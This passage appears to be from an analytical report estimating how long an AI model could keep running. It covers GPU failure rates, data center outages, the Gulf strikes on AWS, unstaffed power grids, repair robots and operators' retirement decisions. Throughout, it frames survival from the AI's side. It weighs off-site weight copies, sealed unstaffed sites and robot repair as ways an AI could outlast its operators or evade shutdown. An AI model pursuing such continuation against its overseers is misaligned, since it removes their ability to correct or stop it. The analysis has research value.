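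*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025), from the Chinese company that owns TikTok, describes a similar search. A GPU made errors only with certain types of data, and not every time, so the engineers could not reliably reproduce the fault. They needed more than eight hours of stress tests to find the faulty machines.

These cases do not fit von Neumann's assumption that each component errs independently and at a constant rate. A defective chip keeps making errors, so if it performs the same calculation three times, most of the results may be wrong. Comparing results from different machines works better. Meta built a tool that runs the same training computation on many servers, with every source of randomness removed, and looks for a server whose result differs from the rest.

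Nobody knows how many silent errors go undetected, since published counts include only those that someone found. The danger is smaller for a finished model because its weights are also stored on disk, so a bad chip can make it give users wrong answers without damaging the stored copy. The AI could lose some of its users' trust before anyone traced the fault, but an operator could restore the model completely.

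### How long a chip lasts

Some estimates give AI chips a life of one to three years, and others six years or more, partly because they define "life" differently. A chip's physical life lasts until it fails beyond repair, but its economic life can end earlier, when its owner would do better to use its space and electricity for a newer chip.

The evidence on physical life favors the longer estimates. Delta's staff replaced four A100s in 895 days. If half of all A100s died within two years, they would have had to replace more than 200. Titan, an older supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, ran with 18,688 GPUs from 2012 to 2019, and its successor, Summit, ran with more than 27,000 from 2018 to 2024. The blogger Sean Goedecke found no sign that Oak Ridge ever had to buy a second set of GPUs for Summit. He also cites an anonymous comment that an academic cluster lost less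 than 20% of its GPUs in six years. That would be under 4% a year, though the comment is weak evidence.

However, Titan needed repairs to last that long. Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues (2020), in *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, analyzed more than 100,000 years of combined GPU operation and reported three rounds of rework, two on the mechanical assembly that held the GPUs and one on their circuit boards. They also found that a GPU's reliability depended strongly on how well it shed heat. Cold air entered Titan's cabinets from below, and the GPUs at the bottom survived better than those higher up. A chip's life therefore depends partly on the building that houses it and the people who maintain it.

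Engineers often describe hardware failure with a bathtub-shaped curve. The hazard rate is high at first, while defective parts fail, then low for a long time, and finally rises as the parts wear out. Delta's record shows the first two stages. During testing, the system had a critical error about every nine minutes, compared with every 1.4 hours in normal use. After that, the hazard rate went up and down with no clear trend for nearly two and a half years. The parts must wear out eventually, but there is no sign of when. H100s have not yet been in use for six years, so nobody knows from experience whether they will last that long under heavy load.

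One to three years is more believable as an estimate of a chip's economic life than of its physical life. How soon it pays to replace a working chip depends on the price of electricity, the shortage of space and how much better new chips are, none of which failure records include. Retiring a chip for economic reasons need not harm the AI running on it, because the operator can move the weights to newer machines. If no operator were left to replace hardware, only the chips' physical life would matter.

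### A cluster that nobody repairs

Suppose that repairs stop, a failed machine never returns, and the software keeps moving the AI to machines that still work. Power and cooling are assumed to last throughout. If the same share of the remaining machines fails in each period, the time until half of them are gone is

ln(½) / ln(1 − p),

where p is that share. With p at 9% a year, it is about 7 years.

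Li and colleagues cite a much higher estimate from the computer company IBM, that 2–5% of servers have a hardware failure each month. At 2% a month, half of the servers would have failed in just under three years, and at 5%, in a little over one.

The AI would survive losing half the cluster. If it starts with 16,384 GPUs and one copy needs 16, the number of GPUs can halve ten times and still leave enough for one copy. The earlier estimate of 107 days used the failure rate on Meta's larger research cluster, which is included in the table.

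| Rate of permanent loss | Half gone after | Too few left for one copy after |
|---|---|---|
| 9% of GPUs a year | 7 years | 73 years |
| 2% of servers a month | 2.9 years | 29 years |
| 5% of servers a month | 1.1 years | 11 years |
| 6.5 per thousand servers a day | 107 days | 3 years |

These times are too short in one respect, because all four rates include faults that a restart would clear. If chips were lost only to failures as serious as those that led Delta's staff to replace them, half would still be working after 80 to 190 years. That forecast isn't believable, because it extends a rate from the flat part of the bathtub curve far past the point where the chips would have worn out. The 73-year figure in the first row has the same problem.

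The times would be much shorter if they accounted for parts that many GPUs share. The first row treats each GPU as separate, but GPUs sit in servers, usually eight to a server. If one dead GPU made its whole server unusable, the same 9% a year would halve the number of working servers in about 11 months, and fewer than two complete servers would be left after about nine years. An operator can sometimes run a server with seven GPUs, so the real times are probably between these and the first row's. The last 16 working GPUs could also be scattered around the building, and they would be useless without working network switches between them. A copy that has to restart also needs a working disk to load its weights from.

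The software might fail before the hardware does. During the 54-day Llama 3 run, automatic systems handled nearly every problem, but staff had to step in for major work three times. Lablup examined 12 series of automatic restarts on the B200 cluster, and only four got the job running again. Manual recovery succeeded only 12.5% of the time, though people may have been left with the harder cases. A large training run with no staff would therefore probably stop for good within weeks, with nearly all of its chips still working. A service made of many separate copies should last much longer, since the others can keep running when one fails to restart.

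## Operating records: power, cooling and disasters at data centers

A cluster that nobody repairs could keep an AI running for years, but only if its power and cooling last. Every server in a building shares them, so a failure of either can stop every instance there at once.

The largest sites need as much electricity as a city. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the biggest, Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment in November 2026. Cooling and electrical losses add roughly a fifth at Amazon's sites, so the whole facility might draw about 1,240 megawatts at its peak. San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. About one in five of the ranking's estimates is wrong by more than a factor of 1.4.

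### How a data center stays powered

Electricity normally reaches a data center from the grid and passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a bank of batteries. If the grid fails, the batteries can power the building for only minutes, until diesel generators start and a transfer switch connects the building to them. When the grid recovers, the switch reconnects the building to it and the batteries recharge.

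Sites typically store enough diesel to run for half a day to three days without a delivery. A generator burns roughly a quarter of a liter per kilowatt-hour, so a site the size of New Carlisle would need about 7.5 million liters, or well over 200 tanker trucks, for one day at full load. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) reports that only 65% of operators surveyed by Uptime Institute, a company that certifies data centers and advises their owners, included fuel supplies in their risk assessments.

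Backup power also has to reach the cooling system quickly. In ASHRAE's measurements, liquid-cooled servers ran for only about half a minute without cooling, which is probably much less time than the batteries last.

Some new sites will make their own electricity, often with gas turbines. According to Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), the developers of the largest proposed AI campuses intend to build and run power plants with no grid connection, while others plan to combine the grid with smaller plants of their own. A site with its own turbines can keep running through a grid blackout, but it usually depends on a gas pipeline instead. Donnellan and colleagues think it is too early to know how reliable these plants will be, especially where a data center company runs them rather than a utility.

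Most operators also keep spare power equipment. In Uptime Institute's *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (2026), 44% said their most common arrangement was "2N", a complete second set, and 40% said "N+1", one unit more than the site needs. Some large AI training sites have much less protection. Donnellan and colleagues describe sites that developers built quickly, on designs like those used for mining cryptocurrency, though more recent ones seem to be better protected. An owner might reasonably accept less protection for training, which can resume from a checkpoint, but such a site would be a worse place to run an AI that people rely on all day.

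### How often sites fail

In the 2026 survey, 47% of operators had experienced an outage with some impact in the previous three years, down from 50% in 2025 and 74% in 2020. Of those affected, 41% called the impact of their worst outage negligible, 32% called it minimal, and 10% called it serious or severe, so about one operator in 20 had a serious or severe outage in three years.

These shares give a rough check on the two-site example, which assumed that a site breaks down once in ten years. If each operator had one site and outages came at a constant rate, a site would have an outage of any size about every five years, a significant one or worse about every 22 years, and a serious or severe one about every 62. The example's invented ten-year figure falls between the first two. The true rate per site is probably lower, because the question covered the whole organization and many organizations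 run several sites. The severity scale also measures money and reputation rather than how many servers stopped.

Power is the leading cause of major outages. In 2026, 56% of the affected operators blamed it for their most recent one, up from 45% the year before. Only 85 and 96 people answered the question in those two years, so the increase could easily be chance, and Uptime Institute suspects that 2025 was unusually low. Among power failures, operators most often named the uninterruptible power supply (39%), the transfer switch (34%) and the generators (28%), all of which are meant to protect the site from a power cut. Uptime does not count the grid as a cause, because it holds that a resilient site should be able to run without it. A blackout that exposes a faulty generator is therefore recorded as a generator failure.

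Human error is harder to count because it often lies behind another failure. A generator may fail to start, for example, because someone serviced it badly. Donnellan and colleagues therefore treat human error as a contributing factor rather than a cause. In their survey, 92% of operators said that it had contributed at least a little to their significant outages, most often because staff had not followed procedures. About three in ten called it a major contributor. The previous year's edition gave a range of 66 to 80%, according to ITdaily's *Human Errors Remain Main Cause of Data Center Power Outages*. The 92% includes operators who saw even a minor human contribution, so the higher number does not necessarily mean that staff have become more careless.

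The surveys count the outages that staff caused or failed to prevent, but not the much larger number of faults that staff fixed before anyone else noticed. They therefore don't show that an AI would be safer in a building without people.

The samples are also far from ideal. Uptime runs its annual survey online and by email, and 801 owners and operators answered at least one question in 2026. They chose whether to take part and which questions to answer, and just over half were in North America and Europe. Uptime also keeps a list of outages reported by the press or on social media, with 122 in 2025, but it warns that the list favors large public services and does not represent outages in general. Neither source has much information about AI sites, because most of them opened too recently. Donnellan and colleagues suspect that these sites may fail more often because of their size and heavy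 energy use.

### Four outages

Late in 2025, workers maintaining the cooling system at a CyrusOne data center made a procedural error that caused the chillers to fail. The site hosted the trading systems of CME, the Chicago exchange company, and trading stopped for 11 hours in markets around the world. If an AI had been running there, its instances would have stopped too, but the operator could have restarted them from the same disks that evening.

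An outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, spread much more widely in the last quarter of 2025. AWS rents out computing and storage, and many of its services rely on a database called DynamoDB. A defect in the software that keeps track of DynamoDB's network addresses spread incorrect records, and the services that depended on DynamoDB failed one after another. The outage affected thousands of companies, many of them for several hours. More generators, or more servers with the same defective software, would not have helped. This kind of common-cause failure limited the two-site example to about a century.

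Such failures seem to be typical of the biggest outages. Donnellan and colleagues list ten major outages from 2025. Software or configuration errors caused four, ransomware three, fires two and a cooling failure one. None was a simple loss of power, though power is the most common cause in the surveys. A power failure usually stops one building, whereas a software error can stop a service everywhere it runs.

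A fire on September 26, 2025 did permanent damage at South Korea's government data center in Daejeon. It started in a fifth-floor server room, where 13 workers were replacing UPS batteries, which are meant to keep the servers running through a power cut, and one of the batteries gave off sparks. The fire disabled 709 government systems. The Korea Times (2025) reported that it destroyed 384 batteries and that firefighters needed nearly 22 hours to put it out completely.

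A week later, staff had restored only 17% of the 647 systems then known to be down. They restored the last system on December 30, according to Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure*. The fire had directly destroyed 96 systems, and Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* reports that none of these had a standby server system. Most had data backups, though, so the government could rebuild them.

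The exception was G-Drive, a shared drive on which 125,000 officials kept their working files. It held about 858 terabytes and had no backup. According to Asia Business Daily's *"We Will Accelerate Recovery"... 858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost*, the government had left it out of the backups because it was classed as large, low-performance storage. Everything on it is gone, although final versions of most official documents probably survive in another system.

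An AI company is unlikely to lose a model's weights in this way, because keeping an extra copy costs very little. A model with 2 trillion weights takes up about 4 terabytes at two bytes per weight, less than a two-hundredth of the size of G-Drive. The notes and logs an AI accumulates while it works are more at risk. They keep growing, each file matters little by itself, and an operator might well decide they are not worth backing up.

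### The strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centers

On March 1, 2026, in the first days of the US-Israeli war with Iran, Iranian drones began to hit AWS data centers in the Gulf. Two sites in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) took direct hits, and a drone that landed nearby damaged a third site in Bahrain. AWS reported structural damage, loss of power and, in some cases, water damage from putting out fires. At one UAE site, the fire department switched off both the main power and the generators while it worked, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. Batteries, diesel and duplicate equipment in a building don't prevent an outage when the fire department has to shut off its power for safety.

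AWS divides each region into availability zones, separate data centers that can back each other up if one building fails. Christian (2026) explains in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* that the strikes damaged several sites at once, so the usual backup arrangements failed. In April, a second zone in Bahrain went down, which took the whole region offline.

AWS's recovery forecasts steadily worsened. On the first day, it expected reconnecting the burning site to take several hours. By April 30 it expected recovery to take several months, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*. On September 15 it announced that it could not recover anything customers had kept only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*,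 adds that work on the other two UAE zones was continuing and that AWS would say more about Bahrain in early 2027.

AWS told customers to move to other regions, and most did, using backups or data they could still reach. The business newsletter EnterpriseAM put its website back online in another region within days and filled in the missing data from copies on its own computers. An AI with a copy of its weights in Europe could have been running again just as quickly, if someone had chips to run it on.

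An AI that loses its data center needs computing capacity elsewhere to keep running. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) quotes the head of an AWS partner company on how scarce computing capacity for AI already is. A copy of the weights fits on a few disks, but replacing a gigawatt of chips could take years. After losing a large site, an operator would probably run fewer instances and have to decide which models and customers to serve first, so an AI could survive the loss but not be run as widely as before.

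The table applies these cases to an AI. In every row the instances also lose their working state.

| Event | Instances at the site | Weights stored only there | Weights also stored in another region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power or cooling failure | Stop for hours | Survive | Survive |
| Software fault across a provider | Stop for hours, perhaps at many sites | Survive | Survive |
| Major fire | Stop for weeks or months | Lost if the fire reaches the disks | Survive |
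| Military strike | Stop until someone restarts them elsewhere | May be lost | Survive unless strikes reach that region too |
| Ransomware | May stop for weeks | Unreadable without the key | Unreadable too, if the attacker can reach them |

Distance protects weights very well against every threat in the table except ransomware, in the last row. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that only the attacker can unlock them, and it can spread to any copy that the victim's network can write to. In 2025 it stopped online sales at the British retailer Marks & Spencer for 46 days, longer than any power or cooling failure in Uptime's list of major outages. A copy on an unplugged disk is safer than a second copy online, wherever the online copy is stored.

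### If the grid's staff stopped work

In all of these cases, people were trying to restore the service. An AI that outlasted its human operators would also need a power grid that ran without staff, and no country has tried running a large grid that way. Any estimate of how long such a grid would last has to be based on how power plants work, and can only be rough.

Coal plants would probably stop first. A plant may have weeks of coal in its yard, but workers have to move it onto conveyors, and the bunkers that feed the boilers usually hold a day's supply or less. Gas plants mostly store no fuel and would run for as long as the pipeline kept its pressure, perhaps hours or days. A nuclear reactor goes 18 months to two years between refuelings, but its safety systems shut it down when something goes wrong and operators have to restart it, so it could stop on the first day or after several weeks.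 Hydroelectric plants would last longest. Many already run with nobody on site, and some could continue for weeks or months, until debris blocked an intake or a part failed. Wind and solar plants need no fuel and little daily attention, but most switch off when the grid goes down.

The grid would fail long before its most durable power plants did. Supply has to match demand from second to second. Automatic controls can correct small differences and disconnect some customers in an emergency, but nobody would be there to rebalance the grid as plants shut down. A grid that depends on coal and gas would probably collapse within hours or a few days, while one with mostly hydroelectric power might last for weeks. Restarting a grid after a complete blackout takes crews at the power plants and in the control rooms, so without them the power would stay off.

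Diesel would then keep a site running for up to about three more days. If software shut down enough servers to cut the load by nine-tenths, three days of fuel would last about a month. But diesel engines need fresh oil and filters every few hundred hours, so some would start to fail at about the same time. Most data centers would therefore stop within about a week of the staff leaving, and the few that rationed their fuel would stop within a month or two. By the estimates for an unrepaired cluster, it would take at least 107 days for half the chips to fail, so an AI without people would lose power well before it lost most of its chips.

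A site with its own solar panels and batteries could last much longer, especially if it kept only a few copies running. Two eight-GPU servers draw about 20 kilowatts, which a fairly small solar installation could supply around the clock. Some of the site's equipment would eventually break, but this could take years.

### Accidents and attacks

Accident records are weak evidence of how an AI would fare against someone trying to cut its power. Accidents happen more or less at random, so a second generator or site is usually still working when the first one fails, but an attacker can choose to disable both. Uptime's list of public outages also leaves out most security breaches, unless they stop a service completely.

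Even the strikes in the Gulf were a fairly mild test. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it attacked Amazon because of the company's support for the US military. There is no sign that it wanted to destroy any particular program or file, and it did not pursue the customers who moved their data to Europe or Asia. Someone who wanted to end one AI would also go after its other copies, and might start with them.

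Someone who wanted to stop an AI would not necessarily need drones. A utility can disconnect a site, and a government can order it to. The operator can also stop the AI without cutting the power. The chance of any of this in a given year depends on who wants the AI stopped and how badly, and it can change suddenly. AWS opened its Bahrain region in 2019, and failure rates from before the war would not have predicted what happened there in the spring of 2026.

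## Field trials: repair by people and by robots

In the two-site example, a crew that fixed a failed site within a week raised the AI's mean survival time from 15 years to 2,600. Real crews do most repairs by hand. Microsoft Research's *Future AI Infrastructure* reports that this work takes many technicians and that a repair can take from many hours to days. Microsoft and Meta are testing robots that could do some of the work. How long an AI could last without its human staff depends partly on how much of the work those robots can do.

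### The work that needs hands

Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Self-maintaining [networked] systems*, explain how Microsoft's technicians repair a bad network link. They start with the transceiver, a small module that plugs into a network switch and converts electrical signals into light. A technician pulls it out, waits a few seconds and pushes it back in, which engineers call reseating. This restarts the module and can improve its electrical contact, and it works surprisingly often. If the link fails again, a technician cleans the transceiver and the end of the glass fiber, because dirt there can interrupt the signal. If the problem continues, technicians replace the transceiver and the cable, and finally the network card or switch.

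Technicians repair servers in a similar way. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026), which describes repairs at Google, reports that each server has more than 100 replaceable parts. If a processor seems faulty, for example, Google's technicians first reseat it, then swap it, and then replace the motherboard.

Repairs can also cause new faults. Hong and colleagues report that a technician who pushes cables aside to reach a part can interrupt their signals. Because of this risk and the cost, technicians rarely service equipment that still works.

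Other staff look after the building. They test the generators and change their oil and filters, replace old batteries, and fix pumps and leaks. Someone also has to receive and store spare parts and bring the right one to the right rack.

Running a data center takes fewer people than its size might suggest. When Meta announced a $10 billion data center in Richland Parish, Louisiana, in December 2024, it forecast that the site would support more than 500 permanent jobs across all kinds of work.

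Far fewer people may be present at night. In 2023, a dip in the power supply shut down cooling units at a Microsoft data center in Australia. DatacenterDynamics' *Microsoft to create team dedicated to data center automation and robotics* reports that too few people were on site to restart them in time, so automatic controls shut down servers before they overheated. Any AI running on those servers would have stopped too. Microsoft's review of the incident found that the night team had three people, and the company temporarily raised that to seven.

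### What software already does alone

Software can detect most faults, restart a machine and move an AI's instances to healthy servers without human help. It can also identify which part to replace. At Google, a monitoring program takes a suspect machine offline for many hours of tests. If the machine fails, another program uses the results to identify the faulty part and prescribe a repair. A technician makes the repair, and the machine goes back for testing. After too many failed repairs, an expert takes over the case.

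Wen and colleagues tested a new AI diagnosis program by randomly assigning machines to either the program or the hand-written rules Google used before. The program cut the average repair time by about 18% on servers with NVIDIA's H100 GPUs and 16% on servers with one of Google's own AI chips. The H100 figure is much less certain because it is based on only 225 repairs. The share of cases that software could diagnose by itself rose from 83% to 94% on the H100 servers and from 73% to 83% on the others.

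The trial is good evidence about diagnosis because it was randomized and took place in working data centers. A technician still had to do the physical work, though, so the 94% is not the share of repairs that Google has automated.

The program also depends on people to learn how to diagnose faults in new chips. It correctly diagnosed 72% of faults on NVIDIA's H200 chip when the chip was released and 94% four months later, after learning from records of what technicians tried and from experts who labeled the true faults. An AI that moved to a new type of chip without technicians would have to get this information some other way.

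Better hardware can remove some of the physical work. Meta replaced commercial network cards, which several servers shared, with its own card, which keeps each server's connection separate. Gupta, Duyck and colleagues report in *From ASIC to Fleet* (2026) that this reduced hardware swaps by a factor of 2.3 and average repair time by 37%. With the old cards, staff couldn't fix some faults remotely. In one case, a card failure cut off the controller they use for remote server management, and someone had to pull the whole unit out of the rack.

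### Meta's trials

Meta has gone further than most companies in testing robots on live sites. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026) summarizes a WIRED investigation based on interviews with current and former workers. Since June 2025, Meta has been testing a pair of two-armed robots from Watney Robotics on network cables at its campus in Altoona, Iowa. The robots work under supervision and are slower than technicians, though the article gives no times.

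Other robots in the trials have narrower jobs. A robotic arm from Kinova turns servers off and on, and machines from ABB reseat parts at a site in New Albany, Ohio. A much simpler device presses the power button on a Mac Mini or similar computer.

Meta already uses robots at several sites to move heavy racks and keep track of inventory. Their problems suggest that even established robots can need a lot of human help. The inventory robots can have trouble with corners and cables. Their cameras record only shades of gray, so the robots can't tell a green warning light from a red one. Workers complain about the time robots spend charging, and they have to move some of the machines between buildings themselves.

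The 80% figure often mentioned in reports of these trials is one worker's guess. The worker told WIRED that a successful cable-swapping system could eventually remove up to 80% of the workload in some roles. TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* applies the figure to "human workload" in general in its headline, and to the number of technicians in its text. No measurement supports any of these versions. Even if the worker is right, people in those roles would still have at least a fifth of their work to do.

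Meta has acknowledged internally that robots cannot yet handle the dense cabling of NVIDIA's GB300 systems, which are among the machines an advanced AI would likely run on. Helen Oleynikova, who runs another robotics company, told WIRED that the field has had "a lot of pilots and demos, but no provable working solution." Meta also says it is short of skilled workers. A spokesperson said "we need more workers, not fewer", but Meta has an obvious reason to say so while it is testing robots on its employees' jobs.

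### Microsoft's robots and their success rate

Hong and colleagues at Microsoft Research define four stages of automation beyond fully manual work, adapted from the levels used for self-driving cars:

| Level | Who does the repair |
|---|---|
| 0 | Technicians do everything by hand |
| 1 | Technicians operate machines that help them |
| 2 | Robots do particular tasks under supervision or by remote control |
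| 3 | Robots do whole tasks with little supervision |
| 4 | Robots do every repair in the data center without supervision |

In 2024 the team was working mainly on Levels 1 and 2 and described a fully self-maintaining data center as "many years away". It also expected the later levels to be easier once robots reached Level 2. That may be optimistic, because Level 4 includes every rare and awkward repair, while at Level 2 a technician can still handle those. Meta's supervised robots seem to be at about Level 2.

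One of Microsoft's robots reseats transceivers. It photographs the port from several positions, builds a three-dimensional model of the cables in front of the port, and plans a path for its gripper that pushes them aside. In *Robust Optical Transceiver Manipulation in Cluttered Cable Environments Using 3D Scene Understanding*, Sarantopoulos, Liu and colleagues tested the robot 30 times on real equipment, rearranging the cables each time. It succeeded in 25 trials (83.3%). With so few trials, the true rate could be from about 65% to 94%.

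In 1,000 simulated scenes, the success rate was 92.6%, but the simulation tested only the planning. It gave the planner the exact position of every cable, and the gripper only had to reach the right spot. The real trials were also fairly easy by data center standards, with a single row of cables and some space between them. Most failures happened at the edges of the switch, where the cables are packed most closely.

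A second Microsoft robot cleans transceivers and fibers. It can inspect an eight-fiber cable in under 30 seconds, faster than a well-trained person, and the whole job takes a few minutes. When it cannot confirm that a part is clean, it sends a request for human help.

Microsoft's *CRAFT*, a page about the company's robotics team, describes a more recent test in which a robot removed and replaced every connector on a switch from NVIDIA's GB200 system. This is harder than reseating one module. Microsoft reports a "high success rate" but gives no figure, so nobody can compare it with the 83%.

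Tests elsewhere give similar results for similar tasks. Engineers at the chip company Analog Devices built a board that imitates a data center switch, where a robot had to unplug a cable, clean its tip and plug it back in. *Industrial Dexterity Benchmark* (He, Laufer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of six versions of the robot grasped and reinserted the cable in 76% of 48 attempts. The other ports were empty because the robot's two-finger gripper was too clumsy to work among neighboring cables. In *Contact Harness* (2026), a robot controlled by an AI agent failed in 14 of 150 attempts to insert a connector. Small plugs slipped in its fingers or looked too blurred in the camera image. At that failure rate, a switch with 36 ports would have about three plugs left for someone else to insert.

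A robot has to know where a cable goes before replacing it. *TRACE* (2026) tests a robot that follows cables by sight. Against a cluttered background, the robot correctly traced about 79% of a cable's length in the easiest arrangements and 65% in the hardest.

Nearly all of these tests come from the organizations that built or bought the robots, which also chose the tasks, the equipment and which results to publish. Such a trial can show that a robot can do a job under the stated conditions, but it gives little evidence of what share of a month's ordinary faults the robot would fix, or how often it would damage something in a crowded rack. Google's random assignment of machines gives a much fairer comparison, and robot trials could copy it. Even that method would not show how a site copes without people, because staff were there throughout to deal with whatever went wrong.

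### Why a repair robot still needs people

Suppose robots fix a share s of all failures and nobody fixes the rest. The failures that remain accumulate more slowly, and the time until half the servers are out of use becomes

T = T₀ / (1 − s),

where T₀ is the time with no repair at all. On Meta's larger research cluster, T₀ was about 107 days if every failure needed a repair.

| Share of failures that robots fix | Half of the servers out of use after |
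|---|---|
| None | 107 days |
| 50% | 7 months |
| 83% | 21 months |
| 94% | 5 years |
| 99% | 29 years |

The table gives the share of all failures, including the kinds a robot cannot attempt. If half of all failures needed only reseating, a robot that reseated parts perfectly and did nothing else would be in the 50% row, and one with Microsoft's 83% success rate would do slightly worse. Making a narrow robot more reliable helps much less than widening the range of repairs it can do. The last few percent of failures matter most for an AI without human staff, and they are probably the hardest to repair automatically.

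The table also assumes that spare parts never run out. Stocking enough GPUs may be feasible. At the replacement rates on the Delta supercomputer, a cluster of 16,384 GPUs would need roughly 65 to 130 replacements a year, so a five-year stock would be only 2–4% of the cluster's size. But the site would also need compatible fans, power supplies, cables, pumps and batteries, and some of these deteriorate in storage. Once any essential part ran out, someone would have to make and deliver more.

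Robots break down too. Hong and colleagues hope that today's data center technicians won't simply become robot technicians, and they prefer small robots with shared parts partly because these are easier to repair. Two robots that could repair each other would provide redundancy, like the two data centers in the earlier example. However, a robot that can reseat a transceiver can't necessarily replace another robot's motor, and both robots would still need spare parts.

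A robot that works on racks could not have helped in the Australian outage, where someone had to restart the cooling units. A site without people would also need machines or remote controls for its cooling and power equipment, and a way to handle faults that its designers had not expected.

### Racks built for robots, and servers that nobody repairs

Data centers could also adopt hardware that is easier for robots to handle. Hong and colleagues say that large data centers contain tens of different transceiver designs. The electrical contacts follow a standard, but the end that a person grips varies in shape, material and stiffness. A standard grip would make a robot's job much easier. The team doubts that humanoid robots would solve the problem, because human hands fit badly between densely packed cables and small specialized grippers can work better.

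The most thorough redesign is still a proposal. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) describes data centers in space whose computers would sit in cartridges that a robot could replace in ten steps. The robot would shut off the power and coolant, pull out the old cartridge, latch in a new one and test it. This would remove most of the fiddly cable work, but the first of the ten steps is to confirm that a suitable spare is available.

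The robots known to work in data centers have easier jobs than repair. Meta's robots move racks, and Angelo (2026), in *Robot dogs priced at $300,000 a piece*, reports that four-legged robots patrol some of the largest US sites as guards.

Another option is to repair nothing and install enough spare servers to make up for the failures. Microsoft's *A fail-in-place approach for sustainable server operations* studies one version of this for cloud servers.

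The best-known test was Project Natick, in which Microsoft sealed 864 servers in a steel capsule full of nitrogen and left it on the seabed off Scotland's Orkney islands from 2018 to 2020. Fewer than 1% of the servers failed, about an eighth of the rate on land, according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026). Microsoft credited the nitrogen, which prevents corrosion, and the absence of people who might bump into equipment or pull out a cable.

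If a share p of the servers fails each year and a site must have N working after T years, it has to start with

N / (1 − p)ᵀ.

A site running for five years without repair would need less than 3% extra servers at Natick's failure rate of at most about 0.5% a year. At 9% a year, the rate of GPU interruptions in the Llama 3 run, it would need 60% extra. At 2% a month, the low end of IBM's estimate for servers, it would need more than three times as many servers as it meant to use. The last two rates include temporary faults, so the real need would be smaller. Spare capacity could plausibly replace several years of repairs if an operator were willing to pay for it.

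Natick is the closest thing to a trial of a data center without people, but it didn't demand much of the hardware. It had no GPUs, and the whole capsule used 240 kilowatts, about enough for 24 modern eight-GPU servers. Teague and colleagues think a large training run would be much harder to leave unattended, because it depends on thousands of optical links that need reseating and cleaning even in a nitrogen atmosphere. They argue that a government could compensate with many spare links and servers, but only at great cost and with long delays. An AI that ran as many separate copies would need fewer of these links, so it would probably suit a sealed site better.

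Microsoft formally ended the project in 2024, and many observers blamed the difficulty of servicing and upgrading sealed hardware. The Chinese company Highlander now runs sealed capsules commercially off the island of Hainan. Both projects used electricity from the onshore grid, which people still repaired.

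## The record of operators' decisions: shutdown, retirement and reallocation

An operator can switch off an AI even when its chips, power supply and repair crew are all working. In the two-site example, switch-off decisions outweighed every other threat, but their rate was invented. A rate based on records of real decisions can replace it. AI companies announce when they will retire their models, and in June 2026 a US government order took two of the most advanced models out of service for nearly three weeks.

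### What an operator can do

| What the operator does | What the AI loses | What would undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Stops a job | Running instances and their working state | A restart, usually within minutes |
| Withdraws access | Contact with some or all of its users | A change of settings, if the users come back |
| Gives the machines to other work | Its instances, until other machines are free | Spare machines |
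| Retires the model | Its public service and most of its position | A decision to offer it again |
| Deletes the weights | Every future instance | Another copy, if there is one |

Only deletion can be final. Training again on the same data would produce a similar model with different weights.

More than one company may make these decisions. Anthropic's models also run on cloud services managed by Amazon and Google, which set their own retirement dates, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. So a model can still be running on a partner's service after Anthropic has retired it.

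### Routine reallocation at Meta

Most decisions to stop a job are routine, and software makes many of them. On two Meta research clusters described by Kokolis and colleagues, each group of researchers has a quota of GPUs, and a scheduling program ranks jobs by their project's allocation, their age and other factors. Once a job has run for two hours, the program can give its machines to a higher-priority job, and it ends any job still running after seven days. The clusters are more than 80% busy and together receive about 11,600 new jobs a day, so jobs are usually waiting for machines.

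These rules limit how long a small job can run much more tightly than the hardware does. At the larger cluster's failure rate, a job on a single server would run for about five months on average before a fault stopped it, 22 times as long as the rules allow. The average time to a fault is shorter than the time allowed only for jobs on more than about 22 servers.

Meta's training jobs lose very little when they are stopped, because their checkpoints are stored separately and remain after the job ends. A training run of several weeks is a chain of shorter jobs, each of which resumes from the last checkpoint. The owner of a commercial service has a limited number of machines and eventually needs them for a newer model.

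### How long models stay in service

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish lists of the models they have retired or plan to retire. The table below combines Anthropic's list with OpenAI's *Deprecations* and a later version of that list. It includes every full-size, general-purpose text model whose name contains a complete date between January 2024 and November 2025. It leaves out previews, the smaller Haiku, mini and nano models, the more expensive "pro" versions, and variants for special purposes such as coding or audio. By December 3, 2026, the companies had retired 12 of the 19 models in the table and announced end dates for the other seven.

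| Model | Date in its name | End of service | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | Feb 29, 2024 | Jan 5, 2026 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 3 | Feb 29, 2024 | Jul 21, 2025 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 (first version) | Jun 20, 2024 | Oct 28, 2025 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 (second version) | Oct 22, 2024 | Oct 28, 2025 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Feb 19, 2025 | Feb 19, 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 14, 2025 | Jun 15, 2026 | 13 |
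| Claude Opus 4 | May 14, 2025 | Jun 15, 2026 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Aug 5, 2025 | Aug 5, 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sep 29, 2025 | Nov 30, 2026 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 1, 2025 | Jan 22, 2027 (planned) | 15 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Apr 9, 2024 | Oct 23, 2026 | 30 |
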